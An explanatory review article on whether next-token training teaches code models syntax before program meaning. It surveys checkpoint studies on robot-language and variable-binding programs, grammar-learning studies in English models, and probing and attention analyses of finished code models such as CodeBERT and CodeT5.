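# Why next-token training teaches code models syntax before program meaning

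## Syntax, meaning and next-token training of code models

Code models are language models, neural networks that assign probabilities to text, trained on text that includes a great deal of source code. Programmers use them to complete, write, translate, explain and repair programs. Developers train nearly all of them first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of existing writing, and only then to follow instructions or solve tasks. The prediction stage doesn't involve running any programs, and the training text rarely shows what happens when a program runs, except where someone has pasted output into a comment or notebook.

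Many researchers hold that this stage teaches syntax, the rules that decide whether a text is a well-formed program, sooner and more reliably than it teaches semantics, meaning what a program does when it runs. A short Python function makes the difference concrete:

```python
def count_above(xs, t):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > t:
            n += 1
    return n
```

The function counts the elements of the list `xs` that are greater than the threshold `t`. With `xs = [3, 5, 5]` and `t = 5` it returns 0, since no element exceeds 5. Changing `>` to `>=` leaves the function valid Python, but it then returns 2 for the same input. Renaming all four variables to `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` makes the text look quite different but leaves every output the same. Renaming is the standard example of a meaning-preserving change, an edit that alters a program's text but not its behaviour.

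### Tokens and syntax trees

Compilers and language models both first split text into small units called tokens, but they split it in different places. Python's own tokens follow its grammar. The *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation lists names, keywords, operators, delimiters and literals such as numbers, plus invisible tokens for line endings and changes in indentation. Excluding the invisible tokens, `count_above` has 26 tokens. Switching to `>=` changes one of them, and renaming the four variables changes nine.

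Language models usually split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in a large corpus, so the tokens need not follow the grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot makes no difference to Python, but it changes the tokens to a dot and the whole word. Li and colleagues made edits of this kind to spacing and to the capitalisation of names, and tested nine models on fixing, summarising and translating code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine, switched between a right and a wrong answer in 6.09% of the cases where an edit changed its input. Average accuracy hardly changed, because switches in the two directions mostly cancelled out. The effect is modest, but the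 spacing edits would not change the input of a system that used Python's own tokens.

After the code is split into tokens, the parser, a part of the compiler or interpreter, builds a syntax tree showing which parts of the program contain which. Using the node names from the Python documentation's *ast* page, `count_above` is a `FunctionDef` that contains an `Assign` (`n = 0`), a `For` and a `Return`. The `For` contains an `If`, which contains a comparison and an `AugAssign` (`n += 1`). If the colon after `if x > t` is deleted, the parser rejects the code. Replacing `>` with `>=` changes one node from `Gt` to `GtE` but leaves the shape of the tree the same, as does renaming. The rules of syntax don't distinguish the harmless renaming from the bug that `>=` introduces.

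### Program meaning

To see the bug, one has to follow the program as it runs. A program state is the values of all variables and the point the program has reached at one moment of execution. An execution trace is the sequence of states a program passes through on one input. On the example input, `count_above` has the following trace, in which `xs` and `t` stay constant.

| Step | What happens | `x` | `n` |
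|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n = 0` | unset | 0 |
| 2 | loop takes the first element | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | test `3 > 5` fails | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | loop takes the second element | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | test `5 > 5` fails | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | loop takes the third element | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | test `5 > 5` fails | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | loop finds no more elements | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | `return n` gives 0 | 5 | 0 |

With `>=`, the two traces diverge at step 5. The test succeeds, and an extra step raises `n` to 1. The same thing happens for the third element, so the function returns 2 after eleven steps instead of nine.

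Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, follow a standard definition from programming language theory, in which a program's meaning is the collection of its traces across all possible inputs. Checking only some inputs can miss a difference between programs. On `[3, 6, 6]` with `t = 5`, both versions of the function return 2 through the same steps, and they differ only on lists containing an element equal to `t`. The usual practical measure is the pass rate, the share of generated programs that pass all of a set of tests. If the tests never include an element equal to the threshold, the wrong version passes. Traces can also distinguish programs that always return the same outputs. A function that sorted the list first and then counted from the end would return the same numbers as `count_above` but go through different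 states. Most experiments check only outputs, but a researcher needs the trace to test whether a model follows the steps in between.

Two kinds of graph fall between the syntax tree and the full set of traces, and analysts can compute both without running the program. Data flow records which values feed which computations. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges encode "where-the-value-comes-from". In `count_above`, `x` gets its value from `xs`, and the returned `n` gets its value from earlier values of `n`. The threshold `t` passes no value to `n` and matters only because it helps decide whether `n += 1` runs. That is a matter of control flow, the orders in which statements can run.

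Guo and colleagues treat data flow as a semantic structure, in contrast to the syntax tree, and *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) uses control-flow and dependency graphs to test whether models have learned semantics. These graphs do constrain what a program can compute, and data flow distinguishes uses of the same name that hold different values. But `count_above` has the same data flow and control flow with `>` as with `>=`, so a model could reproduce both graphs without error and without showing that it can tell whether the function returns 0 or 2. Success on such graphs is therefore evidence of more than syntax but much less than program meaning in the sense of traces.

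### Training by prediction

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. Write the tokens of the text as $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_N$, and let $p_\theta$ be the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The quantity that training reduces, the cross-entropy loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

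Each term measures how surprising the actual token was. It is 0 bits if the model gave that token probability 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and 3 bits if it was one eighth. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. Training makes many small adjustments to $\theta$ to lower the average of these terms over the corpus. The corpora are very large; The Stack v2, a public collection of code, holds about 900 billion tokens according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

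The formula does not include what a program returns. The choice between `>` and `>=` is one term in it, with the same weight as a bracket. The model has to predict that operator from only the text up to `if x`, where the most useful clue is probably the word "above" in the function's name. If the function were named `f`, nothing earlier in the text would determine the operator.

Some older models were trained by masked-token training, which hides some of the tokens and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. CodeBERT, from 2020, is the best-known example for code. Guo and colleagues built on the same idea in GraphCodeBERT. They pick 15% of the tokens at random, replace most of these with a mask marker and a few with random tokens, and train the model to recover the originals. A model filling in the operator of `count_above` this way can also use `n += 1` and `return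 n`, but these do not determine whether the operator is `>` or `>=` either. Much of the early research on what code models learn studied masked-token models, so it is only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

Either task can be used for pre-training, the long first stage that starts from random parameters and produces a base model. Post-training follows, with supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good answers and often reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a reward, for instance for writing programs that pass their tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that success on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, rose from single digits to over 95%, but the models at the top of that range had also been post-trained, so their scores alone don't show what next-token prediction taught them.

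### Two channels in one text

A model that only predicts text might pick up something other than program meaning partly because code contains more than instructions to the computer. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* that code has two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer is to do, and the natural-language channel, mostly names and comments, explains the program to people. Computers ignore the names and comments, but programmers read both channels and use the second to save themselves work. Reading a correct function name such as `quicksort` is much easier than stepping through the algorithm to find out that it sorts.

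Layout mostly belongs to the human channel, but in Python indentation also decides which statements belong together. Moving `return n` four spaces to the right makes `count_above` stop after the first element. Habit is even harder to assign to a channel. The statements `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` are equivalent to a machine, but nearly every programmer writes the first. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained simple language models on Java and Python projects, then rewrote expressions from other projects into equivalent forms. The models generally assigned lower probability to the rewritten forms than to the originals, and a separate experiment found that people preferred the forms to which the models assigned higher probability.

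Such habits are a large part of why code is easy to predict. Classical language models need about 3 to 4 bits less per token for Java than for English. Earlier work summarised by Casalnuovo and colleagues suggests that the simpler grammar of programming languages does not explain this gap, which grew when researchers removed keywords, operators and delimiters from code and the corresponding function words from English. A model can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning what programmers tend to write. In doing so, it learns surface patterns, which are regularities in the text of code, such as common token sequences or informative variable names, that it can use without tracking what the code does.

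Usage patterns are recurring ways of combining calls to a library or language feature to get something done, such as opening a file, reading its lines and closing it. They involve both channels. Each call does real work for the machine, and a wrong order can break the program, but programmers also follow conventions when they choose among the orders that work and name the results. A model might reproduce the whole sequence because it is frequent or because it has learned what each call does, and the finished text will often look the same in both cases. *ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists common modes of usage and higher-level constructs in code among the things that ordinary next-token training fails to capture.

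The two channels also give researchers their main experimental tool, which is to strip the human channel from a program, hold its behaviour fixed, and see what a model loses. As *NatGen* (2022) points out, the formal channel is precise enough to let code be transformed while preserving its semantics. In English, almost any rewording shifts the meaning slightly.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on programs whose informative names had been replaced. On ClassEval, a set of Python classes with long descriptive names, GPT-4o's score for class-level summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. This is unsurprising, because a summary should describe what the code is for, and the original names had made that clear. Predicting a program's output should not depend on names, but first-attempt scores on that task also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from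 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition problems of LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues conclude that names act as cues for memorised patterns. That may well be right, though unfamiliar names could also make a program harder to follow, as they do for people. The models still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly without the original names, so it is unlikely that they relied on names alone.

### Earlier, better, never

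Paul and colleagues write, in a single sentence citing one earlier study, that code models' grasp of syntax is "much better and obtained much quicker" than their understanding of semantics. They are claiming both that models learn syntax better than meaning and that they learn it faster. People often conflate these claims with a stronger one, that models never learn meaning. The three claims need different evidence, and any of them could be false while another is true, except that if models learn syntax but never meaning, the first two are true.

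Testing whether a model learns syntax before meaning requires saving copies of it during training and measuring both abilities in each copy. A gap in the finished model, however large, does not show which ability developed first. An early lead in syntax also does not show that a gap will remain at the end of training, since the model might learn meaning later but fully.

The claim that models learn syntax *better* than meaning is about their ability at the end of training, and it is hard to test fairly. A program that does not parse cannot pass its tests, so the share of programs that parse is always at least as high as the share that pass, whatever the model has learned. The interesting questions are how far apart the two rates are, whether the gap shrinks in larger models, and whether it remains after post-training.

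Poor scores do not establish that models *never* learn meaning from prediction alone, because a bigger model or more data might do better. One clear counterexample, however, would refute the claim in its general form. Jin and Rinard tested roughly this claim, that models trained only on next-token prediction "do not model the formal semantics" of the programming language. They trained a small model on random programs that steer a robot around a grid, found information about the robot's intermediate positions in the model's internal activations, and rejected the hypothesis for that setting. The setting is very restricted, since the language has five operations and no loops or conditions, so `count_above` cannot be written in it.

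## When syntax and meaning are learned during training

Paul and colleagues claim that code models acquire syntax much sooner in pre-training than semantics, citing only *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis* (Naik, Patil and colleagues, 2022). That paper is about CodeBERT, a masked-token model, and contains no measurements taken during pre-training.

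Naik and colleagues asked whether CodeBERT's internal representations reflect what programs are for. They took 255 programming problems from CodeNet, a public collection of problems with submitted solutions, and for each problem a correct and an incorrect solution in each of six programming languages. CodeBERT turns each program into a list of numbers, or vector, and BERT, a masked-token model of English, does the same for each problem description. The numbers from two different models have no common scale, so the researchers compared the geometry of the two sets, meaning which items lie close to which. With $C_i$ as the vector for program $i$ and $S_i$ as the vector for its description, they computed

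$$G^C_{ij} = 1 - \rho(C_i, C_j), \qquad G^S_{ij} = 1 - \rho(S_i, S_j), \qquad RS = \rho(G^C, G^S)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The score $RS$ is high if the programs that CodeBERT places close together solve problems whose descriptions BERT also places close together.

The score was low for the released CodeBERT in every layer and language. Naik and colleagues concluded that current pre-training methods optimise for patterns of form and do not ground code in its meaning. They then fine-tuned the model on code search, the task of matching programs to descriptions, doubling the data with each run. Even the smallest amount of data raised the score significantly, mostly in the deeper layers.

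The paper therefore tracks progression only during fine-tuning, after pre-training had ended. It also has no measure of syntax, so its results can't show that CodeBERT learned syntax earlier or better than meaning. Its measure of meaning is loose, because `count_above` with `>` and `count_above` with `>=` would both count as attempts at the same problem, with the same description as their target. Correct programs scored higher than incorrect ones, but fine-tuning raised both by about the same amount, and Naik and colleagues suspect that the model was matching surface forms. The low score of the released model is hard to interpret for another reason. In that experiment CodeBERT received the problem description together with the code, so it had the relevant information in its input but lacked BERT's way of arranging it.

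Two studies used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to follow small models as they learned the meaning of very simple programs.

### Three phases in a robot language

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch by next-token prediction and examined it about every 5% of the way through training. The training data consisted of programs that control Karel, a robot in a teaching language from Stanford, which moves around an 8-by-8 grid containing obstacles and markers. The robot can step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 of these operations and ran each on five random grids. Each training example gives the five starting grids and the five resulting grids as text, followed by the program. Training ran for about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes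 through the data. The text never includes the intermediate grids between a program's start and finish.

In the test, each checkpoint received the starting and final grids for each of 10,000 new programs and wrote a program, always taking the most probable token. An answer was correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. The other two measures were the number of different programs the model wrote and its perplexity on the programs in the test set. Perplexity is $2^L$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss in bits, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

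For the first half of training, the model mostly repeated itself and its accuracy stayed at around 10%. About a fifth of the way through, it answered every request with the same program, nine instructions to pick up a marker. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, the variety of its programs rose sharply and its perplexity fell, but accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed about the same and perplexity kept falling at its previous rate, while accuracy climbed from 25% to 92.4%. Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

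"Syntax" has an unusual sense in their result, which is often taken to show that syntax comes first. The researchers let the model write only program tokens, and any sequence of this language's five operations is a well-formed program, so every program the model wrote was valid from the first checkpoint to the last. "Syntax acquisition" refers instead to changes in variety and perplexity, and neither is purely a matter of form. A model that gives the same answer to every request can't be right about many of them, so variety more or less had to increase before accuracy could. Perplexity depends on how well the model predicts the next operation. Because the programs are random, the earlier operations probably give little help with this, and most of what a model can learn about the next one has to come from the grids. If so, the model was already starting to learn what the operations do when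 perplexity fell in the middle phase.

The late jump in accuracy is more informative because it happened while the model's fit to the text of the programs was improving only steadily. Better imitation of the text is therefore unlikely to explain all of it. As the model's programs became more accurate, they also became shorter on average than those in the corpus, so in this respect the model moved away from its training data.

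Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model's internal activations tracked the robot's state. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations which way the robot was facing after each operation the model wrote, where it was relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. One probe was linear, and the others had one or two hidden layers so that they could compute more complicated functions. The probes' scores were lowest in the middle phase and then climbed steadily. Over the second half of training, they closely followed the share of correct programs, with $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90. The scores were also high in the babbling phase, when the model kept writing the same program and the probes had very little to learn.

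A high score does not prove that the model itself tracks the robot. The activations might record only the starting grids and the operations so far, and the probe might learn from its own training data what the operations do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean but kept the text of the programs the same. They re-ran the model's programs under a "flip" semantics, which swaps left and right turns, and an "adversarial" one, which gives all five operations a wrong meaning. For example, the instruction to turn right moves the robot forward, and the instruction to move forward turns it left. They then trained new probes to read these false states from the original activations. If the activations recorded only the text, the false states should be as easy to read as the true ones.

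| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse on the false meanings. The gap between the true and the swapped meanings was close to zero in the babbling phase, as expected if the probe was computing the meanings itself, and it widened as the model's accuracy rose. This is good evidence that the activations contain something about the robot's actual state. But the table also shows that a probe with two hidden layers recovered a completely false state 76.1% of the time, so most of its 82.3% accuracy on the true meanings is no evidence that the model tracks anything. The evidence is in the gaps, which are between 6 and 12 points for the reassigned meanings and between 2 and 6 points for the swapped ones.

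The probes could also extract some information about future program states, after operations the model had not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two operations ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the current state would not change. One operation ahead, that assumption scored higher than every probe.

Program meaning is also easier to learn in this setting than from ordinary code. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each operation produces exactly one new state, and the model never has to work out which instruction runs next. More importantly, every program in the training text came with five examples of what it does. Code on the web rarely comes with its inputs and outputs, so a model trained on it has much less evidence linking programs to their results. Jin and Rinard showed that next-token prediction can teach a model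 some program meaning when the text includes the effects of running the programs, and that in their run the model learned it late in training.

### A shortcut, then variable tracing

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task that resembles data flow in ordinary code. Each of their programs consists of 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example looks like this:

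```
s=4
e=9
r=s
h=e
u=r
#u:
```

The answer is 4, because `u` gets its value from `r`, `r` from `s`, and `s` is 4. The other two lines are distractors. In the real programs, the chain from the question to the number is one to four steps long, and the distractors often branch off from it. Wu and colleagues trained a 37.8-million-parameter model from scratch on 450,000 such programs and checked its answers throughout training.

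For the first 800 training steps, the model got about 12% of the answers right, slightly better than picking one of the ten digits at random. It had learned only that the answer should be a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. The model mostly answered with the number on the first line of the program, or the number on the second line if there was one. This shortcut often works because the program generator tends to put the start of a long chain near the top. In the example above, answering with the first line's number gives the right answer for `u`, which is 4, but the wrong answer for `h`, which is 9. Accuracy then rose sharply again to 99%, and it was above 99.9% by the end of training at step 105,400. Five more runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

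By changing the final model's activations, Wu and colleagues worked out how it gets its answers. They ran the model on a second program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, copied selected activations from that run into the original one, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found a handful of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that pass the number along the chain from one assignment to the next. They repeated the intervention on earlier checkpoints to see how this mechanism developed. The model kept its shortcut when it learned to trace variables. When the answer is on the first line, the final model still mostly takes it from there, and the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only where the shortcut would be wrong.

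The model still uses the shortcut on some unfamiliar programs. When the answer was on the second line or later, the model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was below the first two lines, it also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, though no chain in training was longer than four. But when the answer was on the first line, its accuracy fell sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. So a model can follow a program's meaning in general and still fail on easy cases because it relies on a surface pattern it learned earlier. Testing this model only on programs of the usual length would not reveal the failure.

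This is evidence about next-token prediction only if the training loss covered more than the answers, because a model trained only on the answers would effectively be a classifier. Wu and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction over the complete sequence, including the program, the question and the answer. Each assignment takes four tokens, counting the line ending, so a sequence has about 68 tokens, and only one of them is the answer. Guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of about 3.3 bits on that token, so tracing variables perfectly can lower the average loss by less than 0.05 bits per token. The model still learned to trace them. But as in the Karel study, the text contains the result of running each program, and without that last token a model would not need to trace variables to predict the rest of the sequence.

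The training programs mattered too. In early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or a simpler way of sampling variables, models could solve the task with shortcuts and never developed a general method. The researchers had to design the programs so that no shortcut would work on all of them. Ordinary code isn't designed this way, so the third phase may not follow the second as reliably as it does in these experiments.

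The two studies disagree about what a model stores. Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the values of all the variables after each line. At the best layer, the probes got the complete state right only 8.9% of the time, and individual variables that already had a value 30.9% of the time. They conclude that the model passes along the values it needs and does not keep a full record of the program state, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a model can't follow a program, and researchers who rely on probes alone could conclude that a model learned program meaning later than it did, or never learned it.

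Neither study measured syntax in the ordinary sense. The closest result comes from the variable-tracing task, where the model first learned that the answer must be a digit. Wu and colleagues did not report when it learned the form of an assignment.

### Grammar before meaning in English

Checkpoint studies have covered English language models much better than code models, and they generally find that models learn grammar early. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that masked-token models learn syntactic rules in roughly the first 20% of pre-training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Saphra and Lopez in which syntax emerged before semantics.

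In models trained by next-token prediction, the early part can be far shorter than 20%. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", in Pythia-1B, an open model with many released checkpoints. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through the 286-billion-token training run. The model seems to have learned some of the easier cases, such as irregular plurals, before the harder ones, in which another noun stands between the subject and its verb. For OLMo-1B, another open model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of a 3-trillion-token run, though its internal activations kept changing long afterwards.

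These results show that grammar comes early, but they don't measure meaning. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested both on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", which are rare expressions with their own grammar and meaning. For example, saying that someone can't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one, implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. To test meaning, they checked whether replacing "or" with "let alone" made a model more likely to expect a next sentence consistent with this implication. To test grammar, they used sentences that are fine with "and" but ungrammatical with "let alone", such as one saying that somebody *could* lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

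Scivetti and colleagues ran both tests on 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the largest model in the family. Its accuracy on form peaked much earlier than its accuracy on meaning. Its score on BLiMP, a general test of English grammar, had also levelled off well before its scores on the meaning of the four expressions rose above chance. From one checkpoint to the next, gains in form and gains in meaning were almost unrelated. Gains in meaning were moderately correlated with gains in knowledge of physical relations, so part of what the model was learning may have been facts about the world. The researchers also compared 36 finished models. Nearly all those below about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning, although even very small ones did well on form.

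This is the clearest evidence available for the order that Paul and colleagues describe, though it covers only four unusual English expressions. Scivetti and colleagues warn that their tests of form and meaning also draw on different parts of the grammar. Better test sentences let them detect knowledge of meaning in much smaller models than earlier studies had, and they expect that further improvements could show meaning being learned even earlier. "Let alone" was the most frequent of the four expressions and the one whose meaning the model learned first, so the delay depends partly on how much evidence the model gets.

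Activations inside a model also give some evidence that syntax is learned first. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) measures how much of Pythia-6.9B's activations can be explained by average patterns for syntax and by average patterns for meaning. The share explained by syntax peaks much earlier in training than the share explained by meaning, which grows gradually in the middle layers. But the calculation counts anything the two sets of patterns have in common as syntax and removes it from the meaning patterns, which could make meaning seem to emerge later than it does.

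It is uncertain how far these results for English carry over to code. Python's grammar is smaller and stricter than English grammar, which might make it quicker to learn. The English tests of meaning cover what a sentence implies about the world, which a model can often learn from other sentences about the same things. But the value `count_above` returns for a particular list probably isn't written down anywhere, so a model has to work it out.

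### The missing measurements on code models

*Syntax Is Not Enough* (Samant, 2025), a study of program repair, appears to directly confirm that models learn syntax before meaning in real code. Samant trained CodeT5-small, a 60.5-million-parameter model, on 52,364 pairs of Java methods from before and after a bug fix. Every 500 steps, Samant had the model repair 100 bugs and ran a parser on its answers. Halfway through the first pass over the data, 89% of the repairs were syntactically valid Java, and after ten passes 94% were. However, no repair at any checkpoint exactly matched the programmer's own fix.

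The curve is weak evidence about how models learn syntax. CodeT5-small had been pre-trained on code before Samant began measuring, so it may already have learned Java's syntax, and the 89% doesn't show how quickly a model learns it from scratch. Also, in 8 of the 10 repairs that Samant inspected by hand, the model had copied the buggy method. Nearly all the buggy methods are valid Java, so a model that copies its input gets a high syntax score without any grasp of grammar.

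The zero for correct repairs is also suspect. Exact match fails a repair that does the right thing but differs in a space or the order of two statements, and Samant says it should serve as a diagnostic signal, not a final measure of quality. In one of the inspected cases, the model removed the same faulty block as the programmer, but other differences ruled out a match. Samant also estimates that in 5 to 8% of the pairs, the buggy and fixed versions don't differ meaningfully. A model that copies most of the time should get some of those right by accident, so a score of zero may reflect formatting more than repair ability. Samant's results are a good warning against using valid syntax as a sign of success, but they don't establish the order in which a model learns syntax and meaning.

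A study could establish whether a real code model learns syntax before meaning by measuring, at successive checkpoints in its pre-training, the share of its programs that parse and the share that pass their tests. Searches have found no such study. A related one, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), follows OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, through its released checkpoints. But OLMo-2 is a general language model, and Mao and colleagues tested its checkpoints mainly on arithmetic problems, before and after a round of reinforcement learning, to find out how much each checkpoint could gain from further training.

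Their results suggest a complication for future studies of timing. Two checkpoints of the model had the same accuracy, 3.5%, but after the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the earlier one reached 8.5% in its best run and the later one reached 55%. The later checkpoint had evidently learned something useful that was not yet reflected in its accuracy. If the same is true of code, a pass rate near zero early in pre-training does not mean that the model has learned nothing about what programs do. That learning begins no later than when programs start to pass, and it could begin earlier.

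The pass rate has a second drawback for this purpose. It can never exceed the parse rate, so the parse rate will reach any given level, say 50%, no later than the pass rate does. Plotting the two can show how long the delay is, but it can't show the pass rate reaching that level first. Scivetti and colleagues avoid this because both of their tests are choices between two options. For `count_above`, a researcher could check whether a checkpoint gives a higher probability to the `for` line with its colon than without it, and whether it gives a higher probability to 0 than to 2 as the result for `[3, 5, 5]` and a threshold of 5. Repeating this over many programs, with the options balanced so that guessing scores 50% on each test, would produce two curves, either of which could rise first.

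## What finished code models capture and miss

Researchers know much more about finished code models than about how the models develop during training. Some have tried to predict properties of a program from a model's activations. Others have edited programs without changing their behaviour and checked whether the model's answers changed. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and uses models that are small by current standards, many of them masked-token models such as CodeBERT. It is the main support for the view that models capture syntax better than meaning, though some of it is evidence against that view.

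### Probes for syntax and meaning

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) trained linear probes to predict eight properties of code from the activations of five kinds of code model and of BERT, a model of English. Simple syntax was very easy to recover. Using activations from CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model, one probe identified a token's position in the syntax tree, out of 15 common positions, with an error rate of 1.3%, and another identified whether a Java variable was in scope with an error rate of 1.4%. (A variable declared inside an `if` block, for example, is out of scope after the block ends.) Data flow was harder to recover. A probe that predicted whether and how one token's value depended on another's had an error rate of 16.1%.

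The strictest test of meaning used 934 Python submissions to one competition problem, which asks whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. A probe had to separate the 550 accepted submissions from the 384 that gave wrong answers. With CodeT5, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 41% for calling every submission correct. But a classifier that used only which tokens each program contained did nearly as well, and so did a probe on BERT, so the code models' activations held little extra information about which programs were right. *INSPECT* (2023) notes, though, that the dataset was small and that results from one problem may not carry over to others.

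Researchers also disagree about how much training on code adds for simpler properties. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, were surprised by how narrowly models trained on code beat models that were not. In *INSPECT*, most code models beat BERT on only 7 of 15 probing tasks. But Troshin and Chirkova found that the code models beat BERT on every task except judging correctness and readability. The three studies used different tasks, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

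*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, by Ma and colleagues, has the most detailed comparison of syntax and meaning. They studied four smaller models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UnixCoder and CodeT5) and three larger ones (StarCoder, CodeLlama-7B and CodeT5+). They kept each model's parameters fixed and trained small neural networks on its activations to do four tasks with Java and C/C++ programs.

Two of the tasks concern syntax. In the first, the probe predicts whether two pieces of code belong to the same small part of the syntax tree. In `count_above`, the tokens `n`, `+=` and `1` are in the same part, but `n` and the `>` on the line above are not. In the second, the probe classifies the role of each token, for example distinguishing a parenthesis around an `if` condition from one around the arguments of a call.

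The other two tasks concern what Ma and colleagues call semantics. One asks the probe to recover three kinds of link between statements:

- **Control dependence** links `n += 1` to `if x > t`, because the test decides whether the addition runs.
- **Data dependence** links `return n` to `n += 1`, because the returned value may come from there.
- **Control flow** links `n += 1` back to the `for` line, which runs immediately after it.

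The last task covers longer distances than the others, as the probe has to predict whether two pieces of code belong to the same network of dependencies, even if they are linked through several other statements.

Ma and colleagues scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect answers. The smaller models scored above 70% on the first syntax task. CodeBERT scored above 60% on control and data dependence, although it was trained without information about either. Scores for control flow were lower than for either kind of dependence. This fits the idea that models are weakest on what happens when a program runs, since control flow is the closest of these to an execution trace.

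Probes may score higher on syntax than on semantics partly because the syntax questions are easier. Pieces of code in the same small subtree are usually close together, so a probe can do well on the syntax task partly from position, while a statement and the one that runs after it may be far apart. The semantic tasks also leave out much of a program's meaning. For example, swapping `>` for `>=` can change what a program does but leaves the graphs used in these tasks unchanged.

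The three larger models had no clear advantage over the smaller ones on the probes. This is strange if probe scores measure understanding, because StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, can write working programs, and CodeBERT was not built to write programs. Ma and colleagues suspect that the information is present in the larger models but harder to find. StarCoder represents each token with 6,144 numbers, compared with 768 in the smaller models, so each property may be mixed in with many others.

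### Attention heads and fixed rules

If code models had mastered syntax, one might expect their attention heads to connect syntactically related parts of a program. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on about 32,000 Python and Java functions. For each type of syntactic relation, the researchers looked for the attention head that most often put its highest weight on the right token. In an assignment such as `n = 0`, the head should attend from `n` to `0`.

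The researchers compared the attention heads with a rule that always picks the token a fixed number of places away. The rule ignores the program's content, but they chose the best distance for each relation, just as they chose the best head. The table shows how often the best head and the rule were right on Python code for CuBERT, a masked-token model.

| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
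|---|---|---|
| `if` to its `else` | 92.7% | 5.7% |
| `if` to the start of its body | 31.5% | 23.1% |
| Assigned variable to its value | 39.8% | 71.2% |
| `while` condition to the start of the loop body | 16.2% | 48.5% |
| Function name to its arguments | 59.3% | 93.2% |

The heads matched keywords well but often scored below the rule on other relations. Averaged over all the Python relations, CuBERT scored 39.2% and the rule 43.6%. RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text and no code, scored 34.5%, slightly more than CodeBERT, which has the same architecture but was trained on code. In English, a BERT model scored 64.6% by the same method and the rule 47.1%. So the method can detect grammar, and the code models' heads did worse on it than the English model's.

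But many of the errors were near misses. Shen and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers for Python function calls, and 45 were parentheses, which stand right next to the arguments. When they accepted any token in the right part of the program, CuBERT's score rose to 64.3%, compared with 63.6% for the fixed-distance rule and 66.8% for a rule that could also match keywords. Nested code revealed a more serious problem. The best head for `if` and `else` sometimes pointed to a `while` inside the `if` body, so it seems to have matched nearby keywords instead of following the syntax tree.

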